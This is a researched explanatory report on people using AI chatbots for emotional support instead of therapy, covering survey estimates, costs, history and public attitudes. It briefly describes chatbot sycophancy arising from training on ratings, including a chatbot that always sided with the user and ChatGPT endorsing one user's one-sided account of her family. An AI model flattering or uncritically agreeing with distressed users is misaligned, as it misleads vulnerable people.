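# Generative AI as a substitute for therapy: what the public believes and what studies of emotional reliance show

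## What does it mean to use a chatbot instead of a therapist?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have told chatbots things they might otherwise have told a therapist, a friend or nobody. ChatGPT uses generative AI, which composes new text in response to each message, so it can answer a message about a divorce even though people mostly use it for tasks like drafting a letter or fixing code.

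Emotional support means comfort, understanding or advice that a person seeks when distressed, whether or not it amounts to treatment. A chatbot is a substitute when someone uses it in place of a therapist, and a complement when someone uses it alongside one. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises against using chatbots as a substitute but says they may suit some people as an addition to ongoing therapy. People who use a chatbot as a substitute include those who cancel therapy sessions because the chatbot is cheaper, and those who never had a therapist, were not going to get one, and would otherwise have no help.

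### What a therapist provides

Psychotherapy treats psychological distress through structured conversation with a trained professional. It normally starts with an assessment, in which the therapist asks about symptoms, personal history and any risk of suicide while observing the client's tone of voice, pace of speech, facial expression and posture. The therapist then uses a particular method. In cognitive behavioural therapy, one of the most common, client and therapist identify a recurring thought (say, that everyone at work thinks the client is useless), look at the evidence for it, and agree on something to try before the next session, such as asking a colleague for an honest opinion. Much of this is uncomfortable, and a client might well skip it if left alone.

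The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. This definition comes from the psychologist Edward Bordin's model, which *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (2025) describes as the most widely used. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found that clients with stronger alliances tended to do better, across types of treatment and across countries. For internet therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, about the same as for face-to-face therapy. At that size, the two measures share roughly 8% of their variation, so the link is dependable but modest. Some of it may arise because clients who are already improving warm to their therapists.

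Bordin thought an alliance could form outside therapy, with any "change agent", and this has encouraged researchers to look for one between people and software. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* cites a study in which users of a self-guided app completed a standard alliance questionnaire, and their ratings were comparable to those from therapy with a human. The American Psychological Association objects that a relationship with an AI system is one-sided, whatever the user perceives. The ratings don't contradict this, because the questionnaire measures only what users feel about the app, which has no matching commitment to them.

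Licensed therapists in the United States also have legal and professional duties. They must follow a code of ethics, keep what clients tell them confidential within legal limits, and report a risk of serious harm in certain circumstances. A state board oversees them and can revoke their licences, whereas general-purpose chatbots are unlicensed.

### Three kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational AI made for any task and not designed as therapy. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold as a friend, partner or character. A therapy chatbot, such as Woebot or Therabot, is designed to deliver psychological treatment. The American Psychological Association divides them differently. It groups Character.AI with ChatGPT, because neither claims to address mental health, and classifies Woebot among "wellness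 apps". The distinction matters when reading research because a good result for a therapy chatbot, built around a known method and tested on patients, does not carry over to a companion chatbot whose maker earns more the longer people talk to it.

Most current chatbots of all three kinds produce their replies with a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust those numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. The text includes novels, advice columns and forum threads about bereavement, so the model's predictions come to reflect how people usually answer someone who is grieving. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of competing replies, and raters often favour warmth.

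When a user writes that her father died in March and she still cannot sleep, the program feeds the conversation into the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply includes "I'm so sorry" because training has made those words likely to follow such a message. This procedure doesn't require an assessment or a treatment plan, although a developer can instruct the model to attempt either.

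Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, is a side effect of training on ratings, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. The American Psychological Association contrasts this with a therapist's training, which teaches when to support a client and when to challenge one. The association also points out that most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check what a model's advice is based on, and that the data come mainly from English-language and Western sources.

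### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in computers long before generative AI existed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that conversed through a typewriter. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and used templates linked to them to take the sentence apart and reassemble it as a reply. One template matched any sentence in which "you" came somewhere before "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept "hate" and put it into a stock phrase, printing "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

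ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a client's own words back, as the psychologist Carl Rogers did. Weizenbaum chose this role because it let the program hold a conversation without knowing anything about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. People can make the same assumption about a program. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplied the sense of being heard.

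Users readily attributed human understanding to ELIZA, an early chatbot. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes one reaction, and ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that some people were hard to persuade that it was not human. In the 1970s, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts.

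Woebot, which appeared in 2017, was designed to use a similar format for therapy. It led users through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises in a chat window, using lines its designers had mostly written in advance. A psychologist can read every sentence of such a script before a patient does, but the patient may type something the script does not cover. ChatGPT could respond to nearly anything, at any length, but no clinician had seen its replies beforehand. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, belongs to a later group of therapy chatbots that use generative models but are designed to follow a clinical method.

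### Cost, waiting and unmet need

Better software explains only part of the demand for chatbots. SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for mental health services, surveyed more than 60,000 people during 2025 and estimated that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in the past year. Of these, 50.9% received treatment and almost 27 million did not. Among untreated people who felt they needed help, the most common reason for not getting it was thinking they should have been able to handle the problem on their own (72.9%). In the same group, 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. A free chatbot avoids the cost, and someone determined to cope alone may not see using one as asking for help.

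Therapy can be expensive. Zhu, Huntington and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US*, collected the listings of 175,083 private therapists from a national directory in late 2023. The average cash price was $143.26 a session, or more than $1,400 for ten, and about a third of the therapists took no insurance. The true average may be higher because the directory didn't include therapists busy enough not to advertise. Hospitals charge insurers more. *Commercial Price Variation for 11 Outpatient-Based Psychiatric Services* (2026) found a median negotiated price of $170 for 45 minutes of psychotherapy and $223 for an hour.

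In England, NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression, is free to patients. It received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). Among people who completed a course, 89.1% had started within six weeks, and they had 8.6 sessions on average. *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave the mean wait for a first appointment in the previous year as 21.5 days. Adults with common problems therefore tend to get a first appointment fairly soon, though the six-week figure excludes everyone who gave up before finishing treatment.

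Children fare far worse. NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) counted 417,996 children and young people in England still waiting for first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026. Their median wait so far was 328 days, up from 280 a year earlier.

Families in Germany also wait for therapy. In *Mental health, quality of life and mental health service use* (2026), parents who found therapy for a child waited an average of 17.9 weeks from when they began looking until treatment started. The median was only 10 weeks, as a few very long waits can raise an average. For standard psychotherapy in Germany, *Waiting Times for Psychotherapy* (2026) cites earlier studies with mean waits of 11.5 to 23.5 weeks.

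In much of the world, therapy is scarce even for people willing to wait. The WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Governments in some low-income countries spend as little as four US cents per person a year on mental health, compared with up to $65 in rich countries.

### Approving, intending, using, benefiting

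Headlines about "AI therapy" regularly conflate four things: approval, intention, use and benefit. Approval is a belief, and someone may approve of chatbots for lonely people in general without wanting to talk to one. Intention is a prediction about one's own behaviour, and it can be wrong. Someone may tell a pollster that she would use a chatbot if she were depressed, then call a friend instead when she is. Use is what people actually do, and benefit is an improvement that would not have happened otherwise. Someone may use a chatbot every night without benefiting from it.

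*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed surveys from several countries and estimated that perhaps 40% of people were open to using AI for mental health support, while about 27% of AI users had done so. The two figures come from different surveys of different people, so the gap between them does not measure how many people were open to it but had not tried it.

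Surveys are the only practical way to learn what large numbers of people believe and intend. They are less reliable for measuring behaviour, because people forget, and because "mental health support" can mean anything from a breathing exercise to a nightly conversation about suicide. Estimates also vary with how respondents are sampled. In the review by Bodner and colleagues, an average of 19% of people used AI for mental health in polls that verified who was answering, compared with 35.8% in polls that did not verify this or did not report whether they had. A single survey also cannot establish cause. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

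Conversation logs show what people typed, but not whether they have a therapist or how they felt the next week. Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and classed 2.9% as "affective", a category that included coaching and relationship advice as well as requests for comfort. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 27%, because it is a share of conversations and the 27% is a share of people. Someone who uses Claude for work all month and writes to it once about his marriage counts fully in a survey, but adds only one affective conversation to the logs.

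Researchers need a comparison to measure benefit. Last year, 50.1% of people who completed NHS Talking Therapies moved to recovery, but this figure doesn't show how much therapy helped, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and some would have recovered anyway. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. What the trial shows depends on what the comparison group received, since a chatbot that does better than a waiting list may not do as well as a therapist. A four-week trial of one chatbot also doesn't show what a different model would do over a year.

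### Reading the results

Trials measure depression or loneliness on many different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between groups into standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals spread around their average. For example, in the directory that Zhu and colleagues used, therapists who took no insurance charged $155.90 on average and those who took it charged $141.06. Dividing the $14.84 difference by the typical spread of prices within each group, about $47, gives 0.315, or just under a third of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that the average treated person does better than about 69% of the untreated.

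Studies often report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. In the German study of families, 25.5% of the children whose parents sought support began psychotherapy, which is odds of about 0.34. Children with higher scores on a questionnaire about emotional and behavioural difficulties were more likely to begin, with an odds ratio of 1.2. Multiplying 0.34 by 1.2 gives odds of 0.41, or a chance of 29%. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the chance of a rare event, but it raises a 50% chance only to 67%.

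Both kinds of figure usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely the study estimated the number. When the interval for a difference includes 0, or the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. A small study can easily produce such an interval even when the effect is real.

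## How many people turn to chatbots for emotional support?

About one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, say they use chatbots for emotional support. Bodner and colleagues found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users in 19 sources selected from 27,000 search results. Much of that variation comes from pollsters asking different people about different things.

### Teenagers and young adults

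RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed young people about this twice. Bodner and colleagues report that in February and March 2025, 13.1% of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the share was 19.2% of 1,009, or about 8.2 million people. Almost the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a mental health professional.

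Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If both surveys were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from about 3 to 9 percentage points. But RAND's description of the later survey adds "stressed" to the list of feelings. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to get through exam week may well be stressed without being sad, angry or nervous, so some of the rise may come from the extra word.

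Nearly 43% of the young people who sought this advice did so at least monthly, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Of those who sought advice, 63% had told nobody about it and 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, though RAND cautions that chatbots' tendency to flatter users may explain some of these ratings.

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, found a lower rate among teenagers, of whom 12% used AI for "emotional support or advice" and 57% for finding information (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Among adults under 30, Pew found a rate of 20% (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026), which is close to RAND's result for a somewhat younger group.

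The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, found a much higher figure among 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That description is broad, and probably covers pupils who want practical help as well as those who want reassurance. One 17-year-old told NPR that she gets a chatbot to help her prioritise when she has too much to do. A 15-year-old who was scared of failing a chemistry test kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

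Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey of young people outside the United States, questioning about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% is a poor measure of emotional support, since people also ask for advice about laptops and university courses. The 33% is more relevant, but it is far above the 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship. Some of the gap may be due to where people live, since only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

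### Adults

In February 2026, Pew asked American adults whether they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 10% said they do (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share was 20% at ages 18 to 29, 13% at 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over. Pew also found that 51% of adults don't use chatbots at all (reported in The Next Web, 2026), so those who use them for emotional support or advice make up about 20% of chatbot users.

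A week after Pew's survey, KFF, an American health policy organisation, began polling 1,343 adults and found that 16% used AI for their mental health or emotional well-being, according to a review by Bodner and colleagues. People's habits can't have changed much in a week, so the two results probably differ because "mental health" covers things "emotional support" does not, such as looking up the symptoms of an anxiety disorder. Other surveys in the review found 10% among Canadian adults in August 2025 and 37% among people aged 16 and over in Britain that autumn.

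Another British figure comes from a questionnaire that 2,028 adults completed before a trial of AI companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report that 33% had turned to AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support" over the previous year. Most of these people were occasional users, as only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots were the usual choice (68%), and only 5% used a companion chatbot. The sample matched the British census, but everyone in it had agreed to take part in a study of conversations with AI, so people who dislike chatbots were probably underrepresented.

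In Israel, the psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 adults aged 18 to 70 in November 2025, all of whom had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar tool in the past year. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), 29.3% had asked AI at least once for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health. The sample size gives a confidence interval of about 26% to 33%.

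The Israeli result is a share of AI users, as Gawel (2026) states in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. A data page for the same survey, AI PSYCH Portal's *AI PSYCH Cross-Cultural Comparison*, labels the 584 people "general population", which could mislead readers into thinking that nearly a third of all Israeli adults confide in chatbots.

### What company logs add

Chatbot companies can count conversations without relying on users' memories. Anthropic's 2.9%, mentioned earlier, amounts to 131,484 affective conversations. OpenAI's paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put the share of conversations about "relationships and personal reflection" at 1.9%, according to Bodner and colleagues. The two categories differ in that Anthropic's includes coaching, while OpenAI's might leave out a conversation in which someone wants to calm down before a flight. Both figures date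 from 2025, and outsiders can't re-sort the conversations to see how much the choice of category affects the percentages.

These figures look very low beside a widely read 2025 article in Harvard Business Review, which ranked mental health support as the most common use of AI. The article used examples from the forum site Reddit. People are more likely to post about using a chatbot for support during a divorce than about using one to tidy up emails, so a ranking of posts is a poor guide to how often people use AI for each purpose.

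Survey and chat-log percentages can differ and both be right, because surveys measure the share of people who have emotional conversations, while logs measure the share of chats that are emotional. Suppose 100 people each have 100 chats a year with a chatbot. Thirty of them discuss their feelings in a tenth of their chats, and the other 70 never do. Then 30% of the people have emotional conversations, but only 300 of the 10,000 chats, or 3%, are emotional.

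The share of chats that are emotional changes if some people chat more than others. If the thirty who discuss their feelings have 200 chats each, 600 of the 13,000 chats are emotional, or 4.6%. If they have only 50 each, the share drops to 1.8%. All three results are near the companies' figures, even though the proportion of people seeking support is the same in each case.

The number of emotional chats in the logs doesn't show how many people had them. Three hundred such chats out of 10,000 could come from three users who talk only about their feelings, or from thirty who confide in the chatbot now and then. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about reliance. A company could tell the two cases apart by counting accounts as well as conversations.

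### Why the surveys disagree

The main surveys differ in whom they cover and what they count as emotional support:

| Source | People surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All American adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| NEWSru.co.il, on Hadar Shoval's survey | Israeli adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or mental health help, at least once | 29.3% |
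| Kirk and colleagues | British adults entering an AI trial | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Gault, on Gallup's survey | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |

Counting only chatbot users, as above, doubles Pew's figure to 20% and closes about half the gap with Israel. The Israeli definition is also wider because it includes help with mental health, so the real difference between the two countries may be small.

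Bodner and colleagues found no agreed definition of mental health support for pollsters to follow. They sorted the terms in their surveys into therapy, emotional support and wellness support, then counted all three as mental health support. Their estimate that 27% of AI users turn to it for such support therefore lacks a consistent definition. It also averages surveys of AI users with surveys of whole populations, such as KFF's and RAND's, which include people who never use chatbots. Including these people lowers the average, while online samples of enthusiasts raise it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

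Survey results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Pew recruits a probability sample by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which gives people who rarely go online a chance of taking part. Many cheaper surveys use panels of people who signed up to answer questions online, often for money. A pollster can adjust such a panel to have the right proportions of women or pensioners, but this doesn't correct for its members being unusually comfortable with technology.

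Fake respondents may also distort the results. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI bots may supply 30% to 50% of the answers in some online surveys. Even the 19% average for the five polls that verified identities may be too high, because it includes a 2024 survey of 107 members of the public with a figure of 47%. The reviewers judged that survey unsuitable for generalising. The other four polls range from 5% to 16% and average 12%.

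Some of the highest estimates are inconsistent with Pew's. In a December 2025 survey of 507 American adults for George Mason University, 53.6% said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% said they did so daily, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Pew found that only 49% of American adults use chatbots for any purpose. The George Mason survey was meant to be nationally representative, but it probably included too many keen AI users.

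The insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos interviewed 19,000 adults in 18 countries in early 2026 and reported an even higher figure. Iraola Iribarren writes in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* that 63% had used AI tools for "mental health-related questions". That would include someone who asks about the side effects of an antidepressant without being in distress, so the figure is a better measure of how many people use AI to look up information about mental health than of how many turn to it for emotional support.

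Technology companies have also run surveys, but these are weak evidence. Norton, a security software company, reported that 36% of parents said their child used AI for emotional support or companionship. Parents may not know about this use, which most young Americans in RAND's survey had told nobody about. Soul, a Chinese social app, polled its own users and found that 39.9% used AI for emotional counselling or support. Bodner and colleagues include both surveys in their review.

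### Who confides in chatbots most

In most surveys, young adults turn to chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group. RAND found higher use among people aged 18 to 21 than among those aged 12 to 17. Pew, which surveyed teenagers and adults separately, found that use rose from 12% among teenagers to 20% among adults under 30, then fell among older adults. The review by Bodner and colleagues reports a higher average for adults (36%) than for young people (21%), but the two averages come from different sets of surveys, and the adult set includes several of the high online estimates. RAND's comparison of teenagers with young adults and Pew's comparison of adults of different ages are more trustworthy because each was made within a single survey.

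It is less certain how steeply use falls with age. Kirk and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional year of age, which would make the odds for a 55-year-old about 0.55 times those for a 25-year-old. In Pew's figures, the odds at ages 50 to 64 are about a sixth of those at 18 to 29. The estimates may differ partly because the British question was broader. An AI trial may also have attracted older people who already liked the technology.

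Heavy AI users in the British sample were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI. This finding and the small share of people using companion chatbots suggest that many people start confiding in a program they already used for other purposes.

Women and girls use chatbots this way more than men and boys in both the RAND and Israeli surveys. Distress was the factor most strongly linked to how often the Israeli respondents did so, according to NEWSru.co.il, and 47% of those in severe distress had turned to AI, compared with 29.3% of the whole sample. Similarly, 48.7% of 499 AI users with ongoing mental health conditions in an American survey had used AI for mental health support, according to AI PSYCH Portal. Both this sample and the Israeli one came from online panels, so they could share the same bias.

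Surveys of younger people show a similar pattern. NPR reports that pupils in the JED Foundation's survey who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Neither survey can show whether the distress or loneliness came before the chatbot use.

Most people who confide in chatbots may not be severely distressed, even if severely distressed people do so at a high rate. If a tenth of the Israeli sample had been in severe distress, they would have made up only about 27 of the 171 people who had turned to AI. The other 144 would have had milder troubles or almost none, and such people may turn to a chatbot for something quite different.

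## What do people think chatbots are good for?

Americans see chatbots mainly as a source of information about mental health, and far fewer see them as a friend or a replacement for a therapist. In April and May 2025, Park, Brown and colleagues asked 1,155 students at a university in the south-eastern United States and 651 American adults which roles generative AI plays in mental health support (*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, 2025). Respondents could choose several roles.

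| Role | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Informational resource | 79% | 77% |
| Motivational coach | 22% | 34% |
| Emotional support | 20% | 33% |
| Friend | 21% | 26% |
| Therapist substitute | 10% | 30% |

These answers are beliefs, and someone who ticked "therapist substitute" may never have used a chatbot that way.

Adults chose every role except information more often than students did. The largest gap was on "therapist substitute", and chance can't explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 16 to 24 percentage points if both groups were random samples. The result is surprising because most surveys find that people in their twenties confide in chatbots more than older people do, and the adults here were 46 on average. The students were also familiar with the technology, since 93% of them used generative AI.

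Park and colleagues think access to care matters. Students can often see a counsellor on campus, so a chatbot fills gaps between other kinds of help, while adults without that option may have to choose between a chatbot and other help. But the students in their study considered therapists less affordable than the adults did, which counts against this explanation. Access also includes waiting times and knowing where to go, so the explanation could still be partly right.

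How the two groups joined the study may matter more. The adults came from Prolific, a paid online panel, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. The students took part for course credit, whatever they thought of AI, and all studied psychology or computer science. Psychology students learn what therapists do, which may make them less willing to call a chatbot a substitute, and computer science students may know more about how chatbots fail. Surveying students and other 20-year-olds recruited in the same way would help separate these explanations.

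Many people who use chatbots for personal problems see them as advisers or friends. Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) covers 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Of the 475 French respondents who had used AI for personal problems, 64% at least partly regarded it as a life adviser, 61% as a confidant, 54% as a friend and 46% as a "psy", the everyday French word for a psychologist or psychiatrist. One in five regarded it as a lover.

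Only 14% saw AI as "totally" a therapist, while 32% saw it as one "in part". These percentages are based on 475 respondents, less than half of the French sample, so the combined 46% amounts to about 22% of all young people in France, and the 14% to about 7%. Those shares are much closer to the 10% of American students who chose "therapist substitute".

Frequent users were the most likely to think of AI as a therapist. *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), in which CNIL, the French data protection authority, summarizes the same survey, reports that 70% of people who discussed personal problems with AI daily saw it this way, compared with 42% of those who did so weekly or monthly and 31% of those who did so occasionally. Regular use may make a chatbot seem more like a therapist, or people who already see it as one may return more often.

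### What the roles mean in practice

"Information" includes some requests that a therapist would treat as part of an assessment. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, 2025) surveyed 270 people in 29 countries in April 2024, all of whom had repeatedly turned to ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. The survey was in English, and 38% of the participants lived in South Africa. One woman wanted general information about what causes depression and where she could get help nearby. Another listed her symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Others asked whether they were overreacting, or whether what they felt was normal.

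A factual question can also lead to a major decision. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used generative chatbots for their mental health. A 40-year-old woman in China, whom the researchers call Isabel, told ChatGPT that her father had narcissistic personality disorder, her mother had borderline personality disorder and one daughter was the "golden child". She asked what the other child would be. ChatGPT, which had only her account of the family, answered that the other child would be the scapegoat and advised her to contact her family only in extreme situations. Isabel called its guidance "pure science" and said it had freed her from guilt.

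Coaching often means help with other people. Siddals and colleagues group it under "insightful guidance", one of four themes in their interviews. One interviewee came to understand her husband's behaviour and respond to him more helpfully. A 17-year-old left a group of unkind friends after Pi, the Inflection chatbot that most of the interviewees used, suggested it. Sandro, a 48-year-old in Switzerland, found the advice stopped too soon. He said a coach would suggest three things to try and ask about them a week later, but a chatbot left all the discipline to the user. He also noticed that the chatbot always took the user's side. But another interviewee's companion chatbot told her she had become cynical, and she decided it was right.

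People who use chatbots for emotional support value being able to talk without burdening anyone. Siddals and colleagues call this "emotional sanctuary", and most of their interviewees described chatbots as patient, kind and always available. Several of Luo's participants held back from telling friends. One had talked about a breakup so much that she felt guilty raising it again, and a 22-year-old used ChatGPT when she felt suicidal because she didn't want to worry the people around her. But some people were ashamed of finding comfort in a program, including a woman who wrote that she "felt like a loser" for talking to something that was not sentient.

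Safety messages could spoil this sense of refuge. When a user mentions suicide or severe depression, many chatbots give a warning and advise the user to see a professional. Some users experienced this as rejection, though a clinician might think it the most responsible reply. Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, told Siddals and colleagues that she had already called a crisis line without getting help, and then had to argue with the chatbot before it would continue. One of Luo's participants complained that ChatGPT "only told me to visit a doctor".

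The third theme, "joy of connection", is closest to friendship. Some interviewees felt less alone, and one 60-year-old said that practising with a chatbot had made it easier to open up to people. A 17-year-old had cried through many conversations with a chatbot but still called the relationship "an illusion, a beautiful illusion". Others were hurt when a chatbot didn't retain what they had told it. This complaint is becoming dated because ChatGPT can now use earlier conversations.

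Under the last theme, "the AI therapist?", interviewees described using chatbots alongside therapy or instead of it. One man used Pi to prepare for sessions with his human therapist. A woman in China used a chatbot in a place where therapy was scarce or too expensive. Another interviewee, Isabel, asked ChatGPT to play her father, and it produced the forgiving reply she knew he would never give. Therapists also use role-play, but they normally help the client make sense of it afterwards.

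Of Luo's 270 participants, 73% rated ChatGPT as helpful or very helpful for support, and only one found it no help at all. But the study excluded anyone who had used it for support only once or twice, which removed most of the people who had tried it, disliked it and stopped. The interviews have a similar problem, since most of the 19 participants used a chatbot at least several times a week. Both studies are therefore good evidence of how chatbots can help people, but not of how often they do.

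### What people ask for most

Among people who use chatbots for emotional support, stress is a much more common reason than loneliness. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025, of whom 1,343 had used AI for emotional support. Among these users, 49.4% wanted help with stress and anxiety, 42.5% wanted encouragement, 41.3% wanted to process their emotions and 30.2% wanted help with relationships. Only 17.6% wanted companionship to relieve loneliness. Many (44.9%) were experimenting out of curiosity, sometimes alongside a more serious purpose.

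The researchers also asked users to share their most recent message seeking emotional support, and 731 responded. Of those responses, 213 were refusals, filler or otherwise unclassifiable. Only about half of the remaining 518 concerned mental wellbeing or relationships (267). The rest concerned productivity or general knowledge (158) or physical health (93).

The project page for *From Chatbots to Confidants* breaks down the 267 wellbeing messages by topic. General stress and anxiety accounted for 55%, relationship conflict for 12%, pressure from work, school or money for 10%, and loneliness for 5%, or about 13 messages. The loneliness figure may be too low, since people may be less willing to show researchers a message about being lonely than one about a deadline.

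Luo surveyed people who reported using ChatGPT for emotional support. Of the 334 who completed the questionnaire, 64 (nearly one in five) failed a check on their answers, mostly because they had misunderstood the term "emotional support". Surveys without such a check probably count some people as seeking emotional support when they use chatbots to plan their week or look up a symptom.

### Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt?

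Americans are more likely to think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support than help them. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about this in June 2026, and *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the results. The table gives the percentages who answered "hurt", "help" and "not sure", in that order. Most of the rest chose "neither".

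| Reason for using a chatbot | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39 / 19 / 27 | 49 / 23 / 15 | 32 / 11 / 40 |
| Depression | 36 / 17 / 33 | 41 / 23 / 20 | 32 / 8 / 46 |
| Stress | 29 / 22 / 31 | 32 / 30 / 21 | 27 / 13 / 44 |

People are least negative about using chatbots for stress, the most common reason for using them in the seven-country survey, and most negative about using them for loneliness. They might reasonably distinguish the two, because someone stressed about an exam may need a revision plan, which a chatbot can write in seconds, while someone who is lonely needs other people and may see even less of them after finding a substitute.

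Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, but are also more likely to say chatbots hurt. This is largely because far fewer of them answered "not sure", which made them more likely than people aged 65 and over to choose "help" as well as "hurt". Among people who chose one or the other, young adults were less negative than the oldest group: 68% thought chatbots hurt lonely people, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. For depression the figures were 64% and 80%, and for stress 52% and 68%.

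They were still negative on balance about chatbots' effect on loneliness and depression. But only about a fifth of them use chatbots for emotional support, so the critics could all be people who don't. Pew also asked about the effect on "people who use them", so respondents may have been thinking of others. For example, a student who finds ChatGPT useful before an exam may still worry about a flatmate who talks to it every night.

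The French part of the youth survey supports both explanations. Ipsos BVA found that 73% of young people who used AI for personal matters thought it could help someone feel better, compared with 31% of those who did not. Yet in the whole French sample, 51% thought AI could help people feel better and 55% thought using it could isolate them from others. These percentages add up to more than 100, so some respondents must have held both beliefs. The two are compatible, because a conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone and still make them less likely to call a friend.

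Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's results clearly more likely to say chatbots help than hurt. On loneliness, 37% thought chatbots do more to help and 25% thought they do more to hurt, compared with 16% and 43% of white adults. On stress, 34% chose "help" and 21% chose "hurt". They were more evenly divided on depression, at 30% and 26%.

Kikuchi and colleagues note that Asian adults tend to be more optimistic about AI in general, and that racial and ethnic differences in views of AI remain after accounting for education and income. Their favourable view of emotional support from AI may therefore have little to do with mental health. Youth probably doesn't explain it, because adults under 30 as a whole lean towards the opposite view on loneliness. Attitudes in the countries that people or their parents came from might play a part, but Pew's results aren't enough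 to test this. The results also cover only English-speaking Asian adults, and those who don't speak English may have different views.

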